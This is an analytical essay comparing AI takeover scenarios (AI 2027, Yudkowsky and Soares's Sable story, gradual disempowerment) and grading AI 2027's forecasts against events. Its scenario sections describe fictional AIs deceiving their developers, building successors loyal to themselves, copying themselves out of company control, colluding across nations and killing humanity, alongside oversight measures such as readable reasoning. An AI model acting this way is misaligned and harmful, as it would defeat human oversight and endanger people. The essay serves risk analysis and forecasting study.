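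Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. In March, OpenBrain automates coding with Agent-3, which can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. But the multiplier rises only to 4, because programmers have to wait for experiments, which need computing power.

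OpenBrain then sets out to automate the rest of the research, including the choice of experiments. By June the multiplier is 10, and most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence follows in December, nine months after the automation of coding.

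A high multiplier can't last, because research eventually runs into limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that human researchers would halve every year. With a multiplier of 100, AI would halve it every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings are possible, AI would finish them all in 18 to 37 days. The scenario requires only a short burst of progress that goes far enough, not endless exponential growth.

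Sceptics object that the shortage of computing power would prevent even a burst. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander replies that better researchers waste less computing power and that many small improvements add up. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. This is weak support for a multiplier of 50, because a researcher who imagined a few good assistants had little basis for judging what 300,000 superhuman ones could do.

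Meanwhile OpenBrain is racing a Chinese company called DeepCent. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, so its government merges the country's best AI researchers into one project and moves its chips to a single secure site. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. In September DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that pausing on their own would let China take the lead.

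### One vote and two endings

Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. The company rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where it could check the answers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. OpenBrain's safety team finds only circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company.

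In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Soon 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. (In Gallup's real surveys up to July 2026, no more than 1% named technology.) A joint committee of company and government representatives then decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity dies out. In the other, two members vote differently, the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

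In the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few superficial fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Agent-5 is so useful that senior officials soon talk to it for hours every day. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

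In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the next two years seem to go very well, with rapid growth, cures for most diseases and a generous basic income for people who have lost their jobs. People mock the researchers who had predicted disaster. The US and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that it needs new weapons, then propose a peace treaty under which both countries will hand over control to a new AI that the two AIs design together. The new AI secretly serves its two designers. In mid-2030, when it needs the remaining land for its factories, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

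About two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the first mass deaths. People watching for warning signs during that time would see each peaceful week as further evidence that the AI is safe.

In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in dozens of outside experts, who find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model that reasons in English, so that people can read its reasoning and notice any plotting. Alexander hopes researchers tempted to give up readable reasoning will remember doing so as "the decision that doomed humanity". The president then gives OpenBrain computing power taken from five rival American companies, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. That lead gives the company time to build a superintelligence that does what it is told, and it finishes in April 2028.

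DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, and it betrays China in a secret deal with the American AI. A treaty prevents war, and around 2030 China becomes a democracy through a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. But 10 to 20 executives and officials control the superintelligence that now runs much of the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this group could plausibly either give up its power or keep it permanently.

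The authors acknowledge that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. They prefer slowing down to racing but don't recommend either story as a plan. They published their recommendations later in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox of the 80,000 Hours podcast describe as a proposal rather than a prediction.

### Takeover by people

*AI 2027* also describes a scenario of deliberate misuse, in which the AI is perfectly obedient and the danger comes from the people giving it orders. A few executives and security staff at the leading company secretly train its AI to be loyal to them. That AI builds the next generation with the same loyalty, and companies and government departments install the new models without knowing about it.

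Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders. Once AI controls an army of drones and robots stronger than the human army, a coup no longer depends on soldiers' willingness to take part. Someone could also seize power through politics, using superintelligent advice while rivals get worse advice or none. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the loyalists who helped. The conspirators don't need to hold any official position, but Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a president could openly try something similar by claiming command of military AI as commander-in-chief.

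In the slowdown ending, some committee members consider such a plan but don't go through with it. They fear that their allies would betray them, and the AI's readable reasoning would make secret loyalties much easier to discover. The committee also requires every member to approve any change to the AI's instructions and lets each member see how the others use the AI. These precautions would do little against Agent-4, which causes harm by ignoring its instructions.

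### Takeover by whichever AI comes first

The most pessimistic scenario appeared in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will have goals that nobody chose, and everyone will die.

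The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has trained. Sable reasons in a form that people can't easily read, and it comes to want things that its makers never intended. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and finds people to work for it. Later it releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Governments respond by giving AI more computing power and factories so that it can search for cures and replace the workers who have died. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and uses up the planet, and the last humans die.

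Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story as one way of reaching an outcome they consider nearly certain, and they don't expect events to follow it. They compare the future to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which we know will melt even though we can't predict the path of each molecule. Their argument relies on the kind of general claim that Kokotajlo's team tried to do without, so it doesn't depend on whether the virus in the story is plausible.

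They also disagree with *AI 2027* about who could prevent the disaster. In *AI 2027*, two more cautious committee members are enough to save humanity, because OpenBrain then solves alignment within a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to a solution, so a careful company would kill everyone as surely as a careless one. They propose an international ban on developing superintelligence, with states monitoring powerful computer chips.

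### Losing influence with no villain

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, is about economies and states that stop needing people, and it has no central AI character like Sable or Agent-4. It describes two ways people keep large institutions working for them. The obvious way is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is that institutions depend on human work and thought, which is easier to overlook because we have never seen the world without it. For example, nobody had to design the economy to serve coffee drinkers. Most people can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customers earn money too.

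Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Governments tax and regulate human labour but hardly regulate AI labour, which gives firms another reason to switch. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because students won't spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, and employers then find fewer people to hire.

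The authors describe a milder outcome and a harsher one. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or a basic income and the economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford to live, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland and solar panels.

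The argument also applies to culture. For example, citizens might want to protect human jobs by law, but by then AI may write much of what they read. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They give no dates and identify no one whose decision would determine the outcome.

### The scenarios compared

The table compares the scenarios on the five particulars that make a scenario specific.

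| Scenario | Actor | Mechanism | Dates | Observable signs | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, "whimper" | Companies and officials who rely on AI | AI improves the figures at the expense of what people want | None | Good official figures and a vague public sense of trouble | While people still understand the system well enough to correct its targets |
| Christiano, "bang" | Many influence-seeking AI systems | Automated systems fail together during a crisis | None | Smaller failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs | Before society depends on automation that it can't switch off |
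| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Governments, campaigns and technology companies | AI propaganda and censorship divide the public | 2022 to 2026 | Separate internets for separate political camps | None given |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | One misaligned AI and its successors | AI automates research, wins officials' trust and then kills | 2025 to 2030 | Faster AI research and a leaked memo | The committee's vote in October 2027 |
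| Kokotajlo and colleagues, power grab | Executives or a president | Obedient AI replaces the people a coup would need | From late 2027 | A few people gain sole control of an AI's instructions | Before AI runs the army |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The first superintelligence, whoever builds it | The AI pursues goals that nobody chose | None | Few that people would recognise in time | Before anyone builds it |
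| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, states and consumers in general | Institutions stop needing people | None | Labour's share of income falls | While people's work still gives them leverage |

Only Kokotajlo and his colleagues commit to dates. The 2021 essay is the least complete of the scenarios because the part with its worst outcome was not published. In the others, the time when people could intervene ranges from a single meeting to a period of years with no obvious end.

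Some of the remedies conflict. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, merging the American AI projects gives OpenBrain a large enough lead over China to be careful. People who worry about a power grab see the merger itself as the danger, because it puts the strongest AI under one small committee. Keeping many companies in business would spread power more widely, but it would also increase the competition that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, pushes firms to replace people.

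Even scenarios from the same research group can differ depending on the number of competitors. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that no single company led the field at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. A committee that slowed down one company in that scenario would have to worry about the other two.

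Making AI do exactly what its owner wants would have prevented the disaster in the race ending, but the plotters in a power grab also need obedient AI. Obedience might also speed up gradual disempowerment, because managers will hand more work to systems they can trust.

### A sudden takeover against a slow loss

A perfect lie detector for AI would expose Agent-4 in September 2027 in *AI 2027*, making the committee's decision easy. It would find no deception in the world of *Gradual Disempowerment*, where software screens job applicants to cut costs and writes advertisements to sell products, with no hidden goals. A whistleblower would have no memo to leak either, because each company that replaces a department with AI announces it to shareholders as good news.

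Economic statistics have the opposite weakness. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of income should fall for years before people lose most of their influence, which would give governments some time to respond. But in *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company's data centers, and Alexander describes the result as superintelligence in a world that is "otherwise unchanged". Some people have lost their jobs to AI by then, but the main wave of job losses comes in 2028, after the last good chance to stop Agent-5, so an official who waited for labour's share to collapse would act too late.

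Sharing the wealth from AI would help a great deal against absolute disempowerment, since people with a secure income can keep buying food. It would not help in the race ending, where people already have a luxurious basic income when the AI kills them. An international ban on superintelligence would prevent both the race ending and the Sable scenario. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary, incremental improvements are enough to push people out of the economy. If AI that falls short of superintelligence can do most jobs, a ban on superintelligence alone would not stop this.

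A gradual loss of control and a sudden takeover could happen in the same world. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people are economically useless by 2029 and their political institutions no longer work for them, much as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the AI kills them the following year. Christiano likewise thought that a gradual loss of control (his "whimper") could lead to a sudden one (his "bang"). A government that kept people in charge of armies, courts and power stations would be somewhat safer in nearly all of these scenarios, though its economy would probably grow more slowly.

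Which danger comes first depends mostly on how fast AI progresses. Christiano's stories assume that AI spreads through the economy before anything goes badly wrong. He wrote that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the sudden takeover he had called a caricature, with the same problems arising inside a single AI lab. The most useful measure is therefore how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI research stayed at about 1.5 times its normal speed for a decade, there would be time for the slow loss of influence, and the events of *AI 2027* would be much less likely. Labour statistics would be of little use if the multiplier rose from 4 to 50 in six months, as it does in that scenario.

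## Can a scenario be checked against events?

People can check much of *AI 2027* against events, and several have. By most estimates, AI capabilities and investment had grown at two-thirds to nine-tenths of the scenario's pace by late 2026. Its predictions about politics and public opinion were much less accurate. Nobody can yet check the part in which an AI deceives its makers, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to act on the result.

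### From a sentence to a score

In *AI 2027*, the AIs of 2025 "function more like employees". Two people could watch the same coding agent and disagree about whether that had come true, so Kokotajlo and colleagues backed up such sentences with numbers. For example, they forecast that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems.

That forecast can be graded because it includes a claim that could turn out false, a measure, a date and a public source for the result. Many forecasts by AI companies lack at least one of these. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. But it had to define the term more precisely before anyone could prove the prediction false, and it then put the chance of the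 prediction coming true at about 6%. Anthropic had also made no intermediate predictions, so outsiders had little to check before the deadline.

Graders also have to choose which claims matter. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team tried to give its best guess on the important points, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, and then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely, including the AI's exact goals. A real AI with no hidden goals would therefore be much stronger evidence against the scenario than one whose goals differed from those described.

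*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight major predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

### The authors' grades for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading AI company's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and was predicted to reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI had reached that figure by October, so two months of predicted growth took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

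| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

*AI 2027*'s SWE-bench prediction was much too high. It required a gain of 13 percentage points over the previous best score of 72%, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents guessed only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue, whereas *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's.

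One result depends on which prediction the grader uses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. This time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which AI outperforms the best human coders by March 2027. But the authors had mistakenly published a curve that didn't match their model's output, and against that curve the pace was only 0.66. The lower figure seems fairer for grading the authors, since readers saw that curve, but the higher one is more useful for judging whether AI is on course to outperform the best human coders by March 2027.

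The authors also rated AI's contribution to software research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025, not because AI had slowed down.

To combine the grades, the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. Giving computing power less weight is reasonable, because the authors are most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of it. They explained the choice in a footnote.

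According to a note added in July 2026, the pace now looked more like 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. By then they had dropped some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, on which the scenario had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been about right. The rise from 65% therefore partly reflects a change in what they measured.

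### Why the authors don't just stretch the calendar

The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, happens during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. If everything moves at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed, dividing those months by that fraction gives the new timing. At 65% of the scenario's speed, 21 months becomes about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), and 33 months becomes about 51.

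| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 months, January 2027 | 33 months, around the end of 2027 |
| 90% | 23 months, March 2027 | 37 months, May 2028 |
| 75% | 28 months, August 2027 | 44 months, December 2028 |
| 65% | 32 months, December 2027 | 51 months, mid-2029 |

Using the median, which gives 84% instead of 65%, would by itself move the start of the takeoff about seven months earlier, to May 2027.

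Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% row only as a starting point. They expect the computing power used for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the future. Their forecasting model accounts for this and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip research, which would shorten the takeoff.

A more basic problem with stretching the scenario's timeline is that it assumes whatever slowed AI in 2025 will slow it by the same proportion in 2027. But in the scenario, progress is fast in 2027 because AI is doing the research, and AI did little of that in 2025. So although the pace so far is decent evidence about when a takeoff could start, it is poor evidence about how long one would last.

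### Modal and median years

Much of the public argument about whether *AI 2027* was wrong comes from confusion over two statistics. The table gives an invented forecast of when AGI will arrive.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
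| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, which has the highest probability of any single year. The median year is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still see a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his AI timeline. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, objects that he and Kokotajlo had never been confident about 2027. The articles also compared an old modal year, the single year judged most likely, with new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January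 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay looks a year longer if it is measured from the 2027 in the title.

Some articles also mistook a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's own forecast. Lifland concedes that the team had not prominently displayed its old medians or new modal years. A scenario with a year in its title was likely to cause this confusion, and the team did not add a paragraph about it to the introduction until November 2025.

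### titotal and the timelines model

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model to show that 2027 was plausible. In the best-known criticism of it, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) went through the code and found that it could not support the precise dates people took from it.

The most important objection concerns how fast the time horizon grows. The authors gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With their central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. After *n* doublings, the time that has passed is

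*t* = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large *n* gets, *t* never reaches 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into that time. After that, the curve predicts that AI can do tasks of any length. The starting time horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach an infinite time horizon on the same date. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting value in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

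titotal also showed how little the data could settle. METR had only 11 data points, and two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted them about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. In a further exercise, titotal drew six curves, each with some argument behind it, which put superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to 2035 or never. It was also titotal who noticed that the published time-horizon graph didn't come from the model.

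The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Its reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, rejects most of the criticism but reports how much the corrections changed the forecast. One bug that titotal found had made the median nine months too early. With all the fixes, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

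There are two arguments for the accelerating curve. The first is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The second is that the skills needed for long projects overlap, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. The first argument shows that growth must accelerate at some point if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate.

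The two sides also disagree about whether such models should guide people's decisions. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid guessing, since someone who spends years at law school is implicitly betting that AGI won't soon make the degree worthless. It considers a rough model better than intuition alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

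titotal was right that the model didn't justify its precision. Yet even the corrected model gave superhuman coders a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and a government would prepare for most dangers with odds like that. The faults also count more against the published justification than against the story. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, more than a year before the model came out.

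### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The authors have revised their forecasts repeatedly. The table shows their medians, first for AGI and then for an "automated coder", which they define as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
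| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025 their forecasts moved to later dates, partly because of corrections to the forecasting model and partly because progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that coding agents had improved faster than expected. The two main forecasters had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, and now estimated 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him greatly.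 This cut was a matter of judgement, and it shows how much a single AI model can move the forecast.

For the August update they added a simpler method, which starts from how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, or a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

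The answer depends heavily on the first number. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR's lowest estimate, a factor of 1.04, would push it back to spring 2030. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that their three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates. But they chose the parameters for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

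Forecasters who keep getting new evidence should revise often, and revising in both directions is a good sign, but it makes their forecasts harder to check. Kokotajlo's August forecast gives a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, so its absence by then would count clearly against him. Lifland gives the same probability by October 2070. Since August, the forecasts have also applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date will not show whether either man's judgement was good.

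### How 2026 compared with the story

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", as very accurate. One detail quickly went out of date. The scenario's AI at that time is bad at long tasks such as beating unfamiliar video games, but the paper reports that a Claude model beat Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and that a newer one beat Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

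The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. As far as the authors know, China has not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. They still think it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, as in the story. The story puts Chinese models six months behind American ones. The authors' update originally put the real gap at about seven months in one version and about four in another, which shows how uncertain even this basic measurement is. They also doubt that the leading American companies are as secure against hackers and insiders as the fictional OpenBrain.

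The authors' largest error was in predicting public attention, since the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem hardly moved. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them suggested that they should have left public attention out of their estimate of the pace of progress, because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. That is a good reason to leave it out when estimating dates, but not when grading the scenario, which relies on public pressure in the autumn of 2027. The authors still feel that AI has become much more prominent, but a commenter pointed out that they mostly hear from people interested in AI.

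MIT Technology Review made its own check of the "AI 2027" scenario at the end of 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that the magazine found the scenario largely correct on AI companies' revenue, data center spending, power use, coding and hacking. The revenue forecast was too low, since by October Anthropic had almost reached the $35 billion predicted for OpenBrain in 2026. The scenario also predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a march of 10,000 people against AI in Washington, but neither had happened. Voters had turned against data centers instead, which the scenario didn't anticipate.

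Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario felt "roughly on track", with core capabilities ahead of schedule. He pointed to an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. He thought this pace was about five months ahead of the scenario. This measurement matters most for the takeoff, but it is among the weakest because METR relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of it redacted or based on staff estimates.

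Staff estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later tried to run another study but couldn't find enough programmers willing to work without AI. That suggests AI had become much more useful, but without a comparison group METR couldn't measure by how much.

### Grades from other people

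Outsiders have reached conclusions similar to the authors'. Johannes Haus, a consultant, broke the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and until late 2026 put real progress at about 70% of the projections. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, was somewhat more favorable about the early predictions. It judged that personal AI agents were developing as described and that the scenario had, if anything, understated how much programmers would use AI.

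These grades are not fully independent. A critic who reuses the authors' spreadsheet can repeat its mistakes or add new ones. For example, an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts was about a claim that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. That figure came from the authors' own scoring and was actually the average of revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, and valuation, which was behind.

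Whether 65% or 75% is a good grade depends on how other forecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow. *AI 2027* overestimated progress while most forecasts underestimated it, but its error was probably smaller than many of theirs.

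Enough time has passed to test Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in full. The interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Writing in August 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the restrictions in mid-2024 and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The flood of effective AI propaganda that was central to the scenario had not arrived.

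Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios predicted technology more accurately than society's response to it. The 2021 essay is impressive evidence that he understands AI development, though people remember it partly because its predictions did well. Many others made forecasts that year, and few readers go back to the ones that failed.

### What early accuracy says about the ending

The claims in *AI 2027* about the gravest dangers are the hardest to check. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that benchmarks and revenue can be graded precisely, but nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. An AI that had successfully hidden its goals would look the same as a safe one. In the scenario's race ending, people have clear proof only when the AI kills them. In the slowdown ending, the oversight committee brings in experts to investigate, and they find enough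 evidence in time to shut the AI down. A grader without that access would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as models deceiving their developers in tests.

A scenario's early accuracy supports its later steps only to the extent that people with rival views expected something else. Suppose a reader gives the scenario's second half a 10% chance of coming true. Suppose also that the technical progress so far had a 90% chance of happening if the second half is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong, since many people who reject the ending also expected AI to improve. Seeing that progress should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 14%. A critic who had expected AI to stall would have to change their mind much more.

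We can also learn from the scenario's failures. According to Newsroom America, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thinks it has predicted AI models well but has been wrong about their effects on society and the economy. This fits *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that bottlenecks such as regulation slow those effects. But slow economic change is weak evidence about the scenario's takeoff, which happens inside one company.

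The best test of a scenario is a question on which its supporters and sceptics predict different outcomes. Commenters at Second Thoughts disagreed about whether automating coding would be enough to automate the rest of AI research soon afterwards. If AI writes nearly all the code at a leading company for two years and research still moves at about the same speed, that will be evidence against the scenario's central mechanism. A fivefold speedup in research within months would be evidence against the sceptics' view. Outside forecasters take a large speedup seriously, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives a 26% chance of an unusually fast year, driven by automated research, by the end of 2027.

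*My AI Predictions for 2027* offers a rival forecast, and some of the differences would be easy to observe. It predicts that language models will plateau, that no Chinese spies will steal a model, and that no government committee will have real power to pause AI. Events in 2027 could count against either forecast, but some outcomes wouldn't clearly favor one over the other. A theft might stay secret, or such a committee might exist even though AI has stopped improving.

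Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February 2026 that even by the end of the year it would be hard to know whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. Checking the scenario may soon get harder. MIT Technology Review noted that most of its pivotal moments happen in private, and that companies might stop releasing their best models if those become more valuable for internal research than as products. Benchmarks and sales figures would then cover only the weaker public models, and outsiders would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell them about the rest.

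## Does a detailed story make an outcome seem likelier than it is?

Readers who can't check the later steps of a scenario have to judge its likelihood from the story itself, and people tend to misjudge this. Each added detail makes a story less probable, but a well-chosen one can make it seem more probable. People can also underrate a danger because nobody has described how it would happen.

### The conjunction rule

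According to the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. For example, "a war and a blackout" can't be more likely than "a blackout", even if a war would make a blackout much more likely.

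A scenario comes true only if all of its many steps happen. Its probability is the probability of the first step multiplied by that of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 12%. For a ten-step story to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 99% likely.

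Readers easily miss this because they judge the steps one at a time. Each step would very probably follow from what has happened so far, so after ten steps the whole story still feels very probable, although the odds are almost two to one against it.

### Experiments on students, doctors and forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose the second option. The researchers proposed that people judge how well a description fits Linda, when they should judge how many possibilities it covers.

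Experts made the error too. When practising doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have, an average of 91% rated an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

Tversky and Kahneman also ran experiments on forecasts, which are closer to AI scenarios. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the probability of events in 1983. Some people saw only an outcome, while others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

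| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| 115 forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| 115 forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

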